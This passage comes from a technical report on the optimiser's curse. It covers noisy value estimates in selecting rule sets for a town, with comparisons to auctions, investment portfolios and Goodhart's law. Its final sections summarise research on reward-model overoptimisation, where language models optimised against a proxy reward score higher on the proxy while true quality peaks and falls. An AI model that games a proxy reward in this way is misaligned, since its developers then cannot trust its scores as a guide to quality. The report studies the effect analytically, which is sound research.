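| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Disappointment still shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper's printed figures indicated. When a council's best rule is one standard deviation ahead of the next, the corrected disappointment is more than half a standard deviation, whereas the printed figure was small enough to almost ignore.

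Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The printed figures match, to within rounding, the average overstatement relative to the best option, so the program probably subtracted the true value of the best option instead of that of the chosen one. If so, the last column of the table is the average regret. It is zero when the options are equal, peaks at about a third of a standard deviation when the spacing is around 0.8, and then falls. Regret is small at both ends because mixing up two nearly equal rules loses little value, and the solver rarely mixes up rules that are far apart.

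Even when the solver picks the best option, that option falls short of its estimate on average. At a spacing of 2.0, the solver picks the best option about 92 per cent of the time, and the average shortfall is about 0.1 standard deviations. When it picks a wrong option, the other 8 per cent of the time, the average shortfall is about 1.3 standard deviations.

Correlation between the errors also affects the disappointment. In another of the Smith and Winkler examples that Ben-Haim reproduces, two options have equal true values, and each estimate is either too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is usually too high. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so there is no disappointment on average.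 Errors that tend to go in opposite directions increase the disappointment.

In norm selection, the scores for permitting and prohibiting the same action have exactly opposite errors when the permission factor is 1. Suppose both true scores are zero and the errors are normally distributed. One option will always look better than it is, and the solver will choose it. The expected disappointment is 0.80 standard deviations of the error, compared with 0.56 for two options with independent errors.

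### Oil leases and investment projects

A closely related problem was first identified in the oil industry. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, noticed that companies were earning less than they had intended on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. They wrote that the rights had returned "something less than the local credit union" since 1950. Companies bid for the rights in sealed auctions without knowing how much oil a tract held. The company with the most optimistic experts tended to bid the most, so the winner had usually overestimated the tract. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this explanation with a formal model and found that it holds much more generally.

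This is the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who makes a smaller profit than expected. He describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. Picking the highest bid more than cancelled out the typical student's underestimate. Similarly, a council that picks the option with the highest estimate can't count on cautious estimates to protect it.

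In the winner's curse, many bidders value one prize, and each knows only its own estimate. In the optimiser's curse, a single decision maker values many options and can see all the estimates. A bidder can avoid overpaying by bidding less, but a council that takes 0.1 off every estimate will choose the same closing time as before, though it will expect less from it.

In 1974, Brown applied similar reasoning outside auctions, to companies' own investment decisions. According to Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992), Brown observed that forecasts for adopted projects look too optimistic because companies do not adopt the projects with low forecasts. Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from Harrison and March's *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). It means the outcome minus the estimate, so a negative surprise is a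 disappointment.

### Regression to the mean and the satisficer's curse

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. An unusually high estimate is likely to contain a positive error, which a second measurement probably won't repeat. Rasmusen points out that the reverse is true of unusually low estimates, so projects with very low estimates are probably better than they look. Companies reject those projects and never find out, so they see the effect only when projects with high estimates disappoint.

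Regression to the mean also depends on how true values vary across the options, but the proof of the optimiser's curse makes no assumption about that variation.

A decision maker can be disappointed without comparing any options. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) considers someone who accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. Prospects accepted this way are also overvalued on average, because a positive error makes an estimate more likely to exceed the threshold. Marks calls this the most general of the three curses. That seems reasonable, because the option with the highest estimate has in effect passed a threshold set by the second-highest estimate.

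The same thing happens when the solver has no constraints and adopts every norm whose estimated value is above zero. Suppose a norm's true value is zero and the error in its estimate is normally distributed. The solver adopts the norm half the time, and when it does, the estimate is too high by 0.80 standard deviations on average. A council that votes on proposals one at a time has the same problem.

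### Regret and the feeling of disappointment

Authors define "regret" differently. Ben-Haim uses it for the estimate minus the true value, which this report calls post-decision disappointment. Berman and colleagues use it for the value lost by not choosing the best option, and they note that this loss depends only on which option the decision maker picks. Choosing the best option therefore causes no regret in this second sense, even if its estimate was far too high.

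Neither quantity measures how people feel about the result. Smith and Winkler note that people typically never learn the true value of the option they chose. They define true value as what a decision maker would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, while the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting project. What people experience afterwards also depends on luck. Residents could be content with an 11 p.m. closing time that is worth less than its score, or unhappy with an accurately scored rule after one unusually noisy summer.

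### Whether the choice is still the right one

The solver may still have chosen well. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) writes that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, but that the optimiser is not making bad decisions.

If the estimates are equally noisy and the council has no other reason to prefer one rule to another, the rule with the highest estimate is the best bet, even though that estimate is too high. Berman and colleagues support this with simulations. To minimise regret when choosing between two versions, they recommend taking the one with the higher uncorrected average.

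But an inflated estimate can lead to a bad decision later. Gelman's 2007 work with Rogard and Lu concerns decision trees, in which someone chooses an option in each of several possible situations, then averages over the situations to estimate the value of the whole plan. Choosing the option with the highest estimate in each situation makes the whole plan look too valuable. A council that relied on that figure could launch an expensive programme when doing nothing would have been better.

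If some estimates are noisier than others, the choice itself can be wrong. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labelled 50. Each of the other nine contains 45 coins, but its label is 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels are unbiased, and in the commenter's draw they ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who picked the highest label would expect 60 coins and get 45. Of the 15-coin disappointment, 10 is overstatement and 5 is regret. About 94 per cent of the time, at least one of the nine noisy labels will be above 50, so the highest label will be on the wrong box.

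The solver in norm selection would make the same mistake because it ignores differences in noise. An existing rule whose effects are well known is at the same disadvantage as the first box. In Rasmusen's example, the current policy is worth 100, and new policies are worth 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15. Measurement errors also have a standard deviation of 15. A new policy measured at 106 then has an expected value of only 98, which is less than the current policy's value. It would have to measure at least 110 to be worth adopting.

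### Whether good reasoning prevents disappointment

The calculation for the new policy used a prior, which is a belief, formed before any measurement, about how true values are distributed. A decision maker with the right prior is not disappointed on average, which seems to contradict the theorem.

Suppose a decision-maker combines each estimate with the prior to get a posterior mean, the average true value of an option given all the estimates, and then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. The estimates determine this choice, so the expected true value of the chosen option, given the estimates, is its posterior mean. The expected disappointment is therefore zero, however many options there were.

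This does not contradict the theorem, because posterior means are not unbiased in the sense that the proof requires. If true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is half the estimate. A rule with a true value of 1 then gets an average estimate of 1 but an average posterior mean of 0.5, so the method underrates good rules and overrates bad ones. However, among all rules with a posterior mean of 0.5, the average true value is 0.5. Smith and Winkler stress that this property is the one that matters when choosing, because the decision maker knows the estimates and not the true values. An estimate that contains any error cannot have both this property and the unbiasedness that the proof requires.

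So the objection holds for a decision maker whose prior is correct. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that the guarantee fails if the prior differs from the actual distribution of true values. People who know little about their options usually assume too wide a spread of true values, so they correct too little and some disappointment remains.

Thaler likewise notes that the winner's curse cannot occur in auctions if all bidders are rational. But people find the reasoning needed to avoid it hard. In one experiment he reviews, 69 business students bid for a company whose owner knew its value and would accept only offers at or above that value. Any positive bid lost money on average. After 20 rounds with feedback and financial incentives, only five students had learned to bid a dollar or less.

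Managers may do better with decisions they know well. Rasmusen cites a survey in which 80 per cent of financial officers at large American companies thought that revenue forecasts for investment proposals were overstated. Most also agreed that evaluators adjust forecasts to correct for optimism. Asked about the cause, 37 per cent blamed deliberate exaggeration and 36 per cent blamed inexperience. A manager can make a sensible adjustment without knowing that selection alone would inflate the forecasts.

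## How errors accumulate across a set of rules

A town usually needs more than one rule for its park, and the norm-selection program returns a whole norm system. The optimiser's curse also applies to this choice, because each sound norm system is one option, and unbiased judgements give it an unbiased score. But the disappointment can be much larger than when choosing a single rule, because the errors of all the chosen rules add up.

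There appears to be no published study of how noisy judgements affect norm selection. The nearest work on norms, *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020), examines when an artificial agent can confidently infer a person's priorities from behaviour. It notes that different priorities can lead to the same behaviour, but does not cover how to choose rules from the estimates. Some of the results below come from research on project selection and investment, which involve choices of the same form. Formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations. They assume that errors are normally distributed with mean zero and, unless stated otherwise, independent.

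### Rules adopted one by one

If no two candidate norms conflict, the solver adopts every norm with a positive estimate. Take a norm with true score s and estimate s + e, where the error e has standard deviation σ. The solver adopts the norm when e is greater than −s. An adopted norm adds e to the disappointment, and a rejected norm adds nothing. Averaged over many repetitions of the survey, the norm's contribution is

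expected disappointment = σ × φ(s/σ)

Here φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. It is 0.40 at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The expected disappointment of the whole set is the sum of every candidate's contribution, including those of candidates the solver usually rejects.

The town's regret instead grows by the size of s each time the solver adopts a bad norm or rejects a good one. The table gives both quantities in multiples of σ.

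| Distance of true score from zero | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (either decision is right) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.004 |

On average, a norm adds the same disappointment whether its true score is 0.3 above zero or 0.3 below. The solver often adopts the good norm, usually with a small overestimate. It rarely adopts the bad norm, and when it does, it has always overestimated the score by a lot.

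If 100 norms each have a true score of zero and σ is 0.3, the solver adopts about 50 of them. Their estimated total is about 12 and their true total is 0, so the disappointment is about 12. Picking only the norm with the highest estimate would give an average disappointment of 0.75, about one-sixteenth as much.

The usual margin of error does not reveal this. For 50 norms fixed in advance, the standard error of the total is 0.3 × √50, or about 2.1. An analyst who applied that figure to the solver's 50 norms would find a total more than five standard errors above zero and conclude that the set was certainly beneficial. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of norms, whereas the errors left after selection are mostly positive and their total grows in proportion to the number of norms.

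*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) studies a class of problems that includes norm selection. The objective is a sum whose coefficients are known only through noisy, unbiased estimates, and the permitted combinations of yes-or-no choices can be any known set. The opening example has 100 free choices, of which 14 have a true value of 1 and 86 have a true value of −1. The decision maker measures each option three times, with a variance of 2 per measurement, and adopts every option whose average measurement is positive.

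Over a million simulations, the adopted options had an average estimated total of 18.36 and an average true total of 2.97. With perfect information, the true total would have been 14. The gap of 15.39 between the estimated and true totals is what the formula above predicts. On average, the decision maker adopts between 12 and 13 of the good options and between 9 and 10 of the bad ones.

With only two measurements per option, the estimated total rises to 22.33 and the true total falls to −1.87, which is worse than adopting no rules. A council comparing two consultants' reports could prefer the one based on less data, because its recommended rules would have the higher estimated total.

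### Permitting or prohibiting the same action

When the permission factor ε is 1, a permission and a prohibition of the same action have opposite scores and opposite errors. If both are candidates, the solver therefore always adopts one of them. Overestimating the permission's score inflates the total when the solver permits the action, and underestimating it inflates the total when the solver prohibits the action. Each case contributes σφ(s/σ) to the expected disappointment, which is therefore 2σφ(s/σ) for the pair.

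The Czech score for permitting adoption by homosexual couples was 0.07. If that were the true score and the standard error were 0.1, the solver would recommend a prohibition in 24 per cent of surveys. Across surveys, the norm it chose would have an average estimated score of 0.10 but an average true score of 0.04. The Swedish score was 0.56, and with the same standard error the solver would practically never make the wrong recommendation.

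For a smaller permission factor, the expected disappointment is (1 + ε)σφ(s/σ), where s and σ refer to the undiscounted score. The discount reduces the error only in surveys that favor permission.

### The litter example with noise

The original litter example treats its judgements as exact. Now suppose each judgement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. That is the standard error from a random sample of 25 people in a town evenly divided between the two ends of the scale. For simplicity, let measured judgements go beyond 1 and −1, and suppose the town must adopt one of the two cleaning duties. (Permission to kick litter aside would win less than once in 500 surveys if it were also a candidate.)

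Each duty's score depends on four judgements. The two about civility each have a weight of 1, which is half of civility's relevance, and the two about timeliness each have a weight of 0.5. The variance of the score is therefore 0.04 × (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.1, so its standard deviation is about 0.32, slightly more than the true difference of 0.3 between the duties.

| Duty with the higher estimate | How often | Average estimated score | True score |
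|---|---|---|---|
| Clean litter in one's way | 75% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Clean all litter one sees | 25% | 0.28 | 0 |
| Average over all surveys | | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The average disappointment is 0.14. About half of it is regret from choosing the worse duty, and the other half is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the better duty's true score of 0.30. Halving the noise would reduce the chance of choosing the worse duty from 25 to 9 per cent.

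### Which rules benefit from errors

Norms with noisier estimates contribute more to the expected disappointment, whatever their true score. Noise also affects which norms the solver adopts. The solver almost never adopts a norm with a true score of −0.3 when σ is 0.1, but adopts it 16 per cent of the time when σ is 0.3 and 31 per cent when σ is 0.6.

The advantage is greater when norms compete. If ten mutually incompatible norms have equal true scores, but five have a σ of 0.1 and five have a σ of 0.3, one of the noisier five will have the highest estimate about 87 per cent of the time.

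Obligations and prohibitions have a similar advantage over permissions. The permission factor multiplies both the score and its error, so at a factor of one third, a permission has a third of the noise of an obligation judged from the same survey. In the example of ten norms, the five with less noise could be permissions and the other five obligations. If all ten regulate equally neutral actions, an obligation scores highest 87 per cent of the time, although nobody has any reason to require the action.

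When an obligation, a permission and a prohibition of the same action are all candidates and only one can be in force, a permission factor below 1 means the permission never wins. If the estimated merit of the action is positive, the obligation scores higher than the permission, and if it is negative, the prohibition does. This would be true even with perfect judgements, but when judgements are noisy, a town with no real reason to regulate an action will require or ban it according to the sign of the error. The council can avoid this by leaving out obligations and prohibitions that nobody would seriously want, as Serramia and colleagues did with compulsory adoption and divorce.

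Narrow rules also benefit from estimation errors. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) studies policies that assign treatments to people according to their characteristics. It argues that even a highly accurate model leaves errors that optimisation can turn into inflated predictions, and that complex policies tailored to individuals make the problem much worse. The equivalent in norm selection is replacing one general rule with several specific ones.

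For example, a town with four parks could replace a single rule on late music with a separate rule for each park, and divide the same survey among them. Each judgement would then rest on a quarter of the answers, so its noise would double. If the rules were worthless, the expected disappointment would be eight times as large, because there would be four rules, each with twice the noise. Part of this increase comes from the alignment score, which gives a rule for one park as much weight as a rule for all four. If each specific rule had a quarter of the weight, the disappointment would only double.

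The 2018 program of Serramia and colleagues limits this slightly. It forbids adopting all the specific norms that a general norm covers together, so at most three of the four park rules could be in force. The 2023 program does not have this constraint.

### Highly ranked values

A value's relevance multiplies the errors in its judgements, so its contribution to the error variance scales with the square of its relevance. For four values in strict order, the squares are 1, 4, 16 and 64. If all the judgements are equally noisy, the top value contributes 64/85 of the error variance, or about 75 per cent. Its share is 80 per cent with two values and 76 per cent with three, and it approaches 75 per cent as more are added.

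Halving the noise in the judgements about the top value of four would therefore reduce the variance of every norm's score by 56 per cent, while halving it for the bottom value would reduce that variance by less than 1 per cent. If a survey asks the same number of people about each value, much of its budget goes on answers that hardly affect the result.

Errors about different values also cancel out less under a strict ranking. With ten equally relevant values and a noise of 0.2 per judgement, the standard deviation of an obligation's score is about 4.5 per cent of the highest possible score. With the same ten values in strict order, it is about 8.2 per cent. This is roughly the same as with five values in strict order, so adding lower-ranked values makes the assessment look more comprehensive but does little to make it more reliable.

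### Mistakes in the ranking

Ranking two values in the wrong order is a different kind of error, because it affects every norm that promotes one of them more than the other. If an official swaps the top two of four values, each norm's score changes by 4 times the difference in how much the norm promotes those two values. If the official swaps the bottom two instead, the score changes only by the difference in how much the norm promotes them.

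In the litter example, swapping the two values leads the solver to permit kicking, with an estimated score of 1 and a true score of −1. The disappointment is 2, about 14 times the average disappointment from the noisy judgements. The regret is 1.3, because the duty to clean litter in one's way would have scored 0.3.

Swapping the ranking of two values does less harm when the values rarely conflict. Suppose an official chooses from a large number of compatible norms. The norms' effects on each value are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread for both values. The relevances should be 2 and 1, but the official has swapped them. If the two effects are uncorrelated, the chosen norms deliver 80 per cent of the best attainable total. At a correlation of −0.5 they deliver half of it, and at −0.8 they deliver nothing. If the correlation is below −0.8, adopting no norms would be better.

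In all these cases, the estimated total equals the best attainable total, so the mistake can't be detected from the score. A council can at least swap neighbouring ranks whose order is uncertain and rerun the solver to see whether the recommendation changes.

### Shared errors

Errors in different norms' scores are often related. One annotator may rate everything too generously, or many respondents may misread the same scale. The effect of these related errors depends on whether the number of adopted norms is fixed.

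In *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, Kettunen and Salo (2017) simulated choosing one project from four. The true values had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the estimation errors also had a standard deviation of 2. With unrelated true values and independent errors, the average disappointment was 1.46. It fell to 0.84 when the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to zero when all four projects had the same error, because a shared error doesn't affect which project is chosen.

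Correlation between the true values had the opposite effect. When the projects' true values were perfectly correlated and the errors were independent, the average disappointment was 2.06, because the projects were equally good and only the errors determined the choice.

If the solver may adopt any number of norms, a shared error does not cancel out. Suppose the 100 worthless norms from the earlier example, with a σ of 0.3, all have the same error. When the error is negative, the solver adopts nothing and there is no disappointment. When it is positive, the solver adopts all 100 norms and overestimates their total value by 24 on average. The expected disappointment is still 12, because the formula for each norm does not depend on the other norms' errors.

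With independent errors, however, the disappointment would be between 8.5 and 15.4 in about 95 per cent of surveys, so a council could predict it fairly well. With a shared error, it is zero half the time and has no fixed upper limit otherwise. A generous annotator could therefore lead a town to adopt a hundred useless rules, though the same generosity would do no harm if the town were choosing only one rule.

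Two judgements within a single norm can also share an error, as in the European survey illustration, where one answer supplied both judgements of an action. This doubles the error variance of the norm's score compared with two independent, equally noisy judgements.

### Constraints

Constraints usually reduce the total disappointment because they limit how many overestimated norms can be in force together. But they also make the norms compete for selection, which increases the average overestimate among the norms selected.

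The formula for free choice needs only one change to handle constraints. Gupta and colleagues prove that making one option's estimate more favourable never removes that option from the solution. So, with the other norms' estimates held fixed, each norm has a threshold t and enters the solution when its own estimate exceeds t. The threshold is the estimated value the town would give up elsewhere by adopting the norm. The norm's expected contribution to the disappointment is σφ((t − s)/σ), averaged over the thresholds that arise in different surveys.

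Without constraints, t is always zero, and the norms with true scores near zero contribute most. Constraints increase the contribution of norms whose true scores are close to those of the norms they compete with. A norm with a true score of 0.9 and a σ of 0.3 contributes only about 0.001 under free choice, because the solver almost always adopts it. If adopting it means giving up other norms with a combined estimate of 0.9, its contribution rises to 0.12. A council therefore can't assume that a clearly beneficial norm has a reliable score if that norm had to beat other good ones.

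The next table shows results for the 100 worthless norms under different constraints, again with independent errors and a σ of 0.3. The solver may always leave a place empty.

| Constraint | Norms adopted | Total disappointment | Disappointment per adopted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 12.0 | 0.24 |
| 50 incompatible pairs | 38 | 10.2 | 0.27 |
| Budget for ten norms | 10 | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| Ten groups of ten, at most one norm from each | 10 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
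| At most one norm overall | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Incompatible pairs reduce the total only slightly, because in many pairs at most one norm has a positive estimate. If each pair consists of a permission and a prohibition of the same action, with a permission factor of 1, the constraint has no effect. The two norms' errors are opposite, so their estimates are never both positive, and the total stays at 12.

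A real list of proposals would combine several of these constraints. The 2018 program of Serramia and colleagues handles incompatible norms, a budget, and substitutes, which are norms that do the same job. In their airport example, registering passports and filling in a form with passport information are substitutes. Such norms probably have similar true scores, so errors strongly influence which one is chosen, but the regret from choosing the wrong one is small.

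Kettunen and Salo found the same effect of competition in project selection. When the decision maker chose two small projects instead of one large project of the same expected total value, average disappointment fell from 1.20 to 0.60 with three proposals, and from 2.18 to 1.80 with ten. The drop was smaller with ten proposals because choosing two from ten leaves much more room for selection than choosing two from three.

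They also worked through an example of choosing ten proposals from 40. The ten highest estimates added up to 125, whereas ten proposals picked at random would be worth 100 on average. After correction for noise, the chosen ten were expected to be worth about 113, so roughly half of the apparent gain from selection was error.

The risk estimate was also too optimistic. A conventional calculation gave only a 5 per cent chance that the ten projects would be worth less than 115. The corrected figure was 105. The conventional "bad case" of 115 was therefore better than the average result the decision maker should have expected.

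A constraint on estimated risk can make this worse. Kettunen and Salo considered a decision maker who requires the estimated bad case to stay above a set level. Raising that level improved the true bad case, but improved the estimated one more. Overestimated projects are more likely to meet the requirement, so a stricter requirement selects for overestimation. A council that accepted only norm systems with a high estimated worst case would have the same problem.

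### Comparison with investment portfolios

Investors have known about this problem for decades. In the mean-variance method, which Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates the expected return of each asset and how the returns vary together. An optimiser then finds the portfolio with the lowest variance for a given expected return. Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in these estimates. He added that, without constraints, the method can do worse than putting the same amount into each asset.

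Later research supports him. *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) explains that the optimiser puts the most money into the assets whose returns are most overestimated, and that small changes in the estimates can cause large, implausible changes in the portfolio. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) reports that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances, which measure how returns vary together. It also cites a 2009 study by DeMiguel and colleagues in which many sophisticated methods failed to beat equal weighting on new data. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) adds that the optimised portfolio needs a large sample to outperform equal weighting.

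The alignment score of a norm system has no covariance term, so errors in judgements correspond to errors in expected returns, which are more damaging than errors in covariances. But norm selection limits the damage because the solver can adopt each norm only once, however high its estimate, while an unconstrained investor can keep putting more money into an overestimated asset. If the norms are all worthless and the solver can choose freely among them, doubling the noise doubles the expected disappointment. If the assets are all worthless and uncorrelated, with known variances and no limit on the size of each investment, doubling the noise quadruples the expected disappointment, because the error inflates both the amount invested and the expected return on each unit of money.

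Portfolio optimisation also has defenders. Michaud himself considered it better than many improvised methods at using information and combining a client's aims with constraints. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) argues that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from the mean-variance method. It supports this with mathematics, simulations and tests on new data that include transaction costs. In its analysis, such investors do better when they consider more assets, although a longer list also creates more chances for error.

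*Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo, 2014) shows that taking uncertainty into account when choosing a set of projects increases the set's expected true value. So estimation errors can reduce the true value of the chosen set as well as cause disappointment, and part of that loss is avoidable.

For a town council, the closest equivalent of equal weighting is to adopt every compatible proposal that passes a basic screening. Suppose 100 compatible proposals pass the screening, and their true scores average 0.2. Adopting all of them would give a total true score of 20. If the council instead adopted only the proposals with positive estimates, it would adopt about 74 in both of the following cases.

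In one town, the proposals are similar in quality (their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1) and the judgements are poor (their errors have a standard deviation of 0.3). The solver's choice has an estimated total of 25 on average but a true total of only 16, which is worse than adopting everything. In another town, the two standard deviations are swapped. The estimated total again averages 25, but the true total is 24, which is better than adopting everything. The estimates have the same average and spread in both towns, so neither council could tell whether optimisation was worthwhile without knowing how much of the spread comes from error.

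## When harder optimisation lowers true value

A council can optimise harder by collecting more candidate rules, adding narrower versions of existing ones, or relaxing the limits on which rules the solver may combine. Each change gives the solver more permitted sets to compare, so the highest estimated score cannot fall. Disappointment usually grows as the search widens, but disappointment alone leaves nobody worse off. A town that expected 0.40 from its music rule and got 0.25 does better than a town that correctly expected 0.20. A wider search does harm when it lowers the true value of the chosen rules.

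### When a higher estimate is still good news

Suppose the true values of the candidates are normally distributed, and each estimate adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The expected true value of a candidate, given its estimate, is then

mean + (estimate − mean) × Var(true values) / (Var(true values) + Var(errors))

The formula appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The fraction at the end of the formula lies between 0 and 1. If it is one half, a search that raises the winning estimate by 0.2 raises both the expected true value and the disappointment by 0.1. Poor estimates push the fraction towards zero, where further search is pointless but does no harm.

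The formula assumes that all the options have the same prior mean and the same amount of noise. When they differ, even ordinary noise can cause harm. For example, the earlier town with similar proposals and poor judgements would have done better to adopt everything than to follow the solver. By the formula, rejecting a proposal there made sense only if its estimate was below −1.8, rather than just below zero.

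### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail like this. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, sees only a metric, and permits only states where the metric exceeds some threshold. In norm selection, the value estimate is the metric and the true value is the goal.

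**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because a high score on the metric reflects both a high true value and some lucky noise. The same mechanism causes the optimiser's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes this type as the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning handles it, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid it. Both are right, because a prior corrects the expected value but doesn't remove the noise from the measurement.

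In the **extremal** case, the metric tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but stops tracking it in extreme ones. The metric may be a simplification that only works in the familiar range, or the world may work differently outside that range. Suppose ten restrictions on using a park each score 0.1 alone, but each pair in force together lowers the total value by 0.03 because fewer people come. The additive score for all ten is 1, so the solver adopts them all, but their true value is −0.35. Any four of them would have been worth 0.22. This happens even though each rule's individual score is accurate and free of noise.

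A **causal** failure occurs when intervening on the metric breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in test-taking raises their marks but makes the marks less informative about their other skills. If a simulation measures quiet by the number of noise complaints, a rule that abolishes the complaints line will score well even if the noise continues.

In the **adversarial** case, other people respond to the metric for their own purposes. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Residents who exaggerate their answers to a survey about park music do something similar.

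### Heavy-tailed errors

Even regressional errors can cause harm if a few of them are very large. Suppose the true scores of candidate rules have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. One in a thousand estimates is too high by 1, for example because a clerk entered 1 instead of −1 in a judgement with a relevance of 1, and the rest are exact. The council adopts only the rule with the highest estimate.

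| Candidates | Average estimate of the chosen rule | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 0.15 |

With 100 candidates, there is usually no slip, and the search finds a good rule. With 1,000, there usually is one, and the affected rule is chosen regardless of its true value. The average true value recovers slightly at 10,000 because there are about ten such rules to choose from. Without any slips, it would have kept rising, to 0.32 at 1,000 candidates and 0.39 at 10,000.

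Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. The paper considers the options whose estimates exceed a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of true value, and have much heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of these options falls to the average of all options. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these options grows without limit.

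The difference comes from how very high estimates arise. With light-tailed errors, a very high estimate most likely combines a large true value with a large error, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from one gigantic error that is unrelated to the option's merit. These theorems describe the limit, so they do not imply that every extra step of search does damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports the stronger result that, when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower true value.

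Judgements in norm selection run from −1 to 1, so their errors are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The slips in the table are also bounded. In practice, the danger depends on whether the rare errors are large compared with the differences between candidates, and whether the search is wide enough to find them. Relevance makes large errors easier to produce. With ten values in strict order, the top value has a relevance of 512, so one reversed sign there can outweigh the other nine values together.

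### Errors that depend on true value

Harder optimisation can lower true value even when errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on how good the option is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every estimate is unbiased. True values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options within 1 of the mean have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and all other estimates are exact.

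The average true value of the options with estimates above 1 is 0.74. For estimates above 2 it is 0.57, and for estimates above 3 it is 0.34. Options that are truly worth 3 are so rare that mediocre options with lucky estimates outnumber them. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for ever higher thresholds. The correct limit is 1, the top of the noisy range, but the average bottoms out at around 0.32 before it climbs towards 1.)

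Something like this could happen when selecting norms. In the kidney transplant studies, people's answers were least stable when the two patients were most evenly matched. If the same holds for rules, people judge excellent and terrible rules consistently, and scores are noisiest for rules whose merits and drawbacks nearly balance. Surveying more people about those rules would reduce the effect.

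### Reward models and best-of-n selection

Most of the experimental evidence comes from language models. Developers want a model to give responses that people like, but asking people about every response is too expensive. Instead, they have people compare pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. The reward model's score for a response is called the proxy reward. To study the errors in this score, researchers also need an independent one, the gold reward, which usually comes from a larger or more capable model used in place of human judges.

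The simplest way to optimise the proxy reward is best-of-n selection, which generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning instead repeatedly adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method has moved from the original model. If the original model gives response y a probability p(y) and the optimised one gives it q(y), the divergence is the sum of q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y)) over all responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and 8 nats for 8,192. Each further nat requires almost three times as many responses.

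### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues carried out the first systematic measurements. Their gold reward came from a model with 6 billion parameters, whose preferences they used to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. As they optimised harder, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

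- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times as many nats. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the responses did not make the gold reward peak noticeably sooner.

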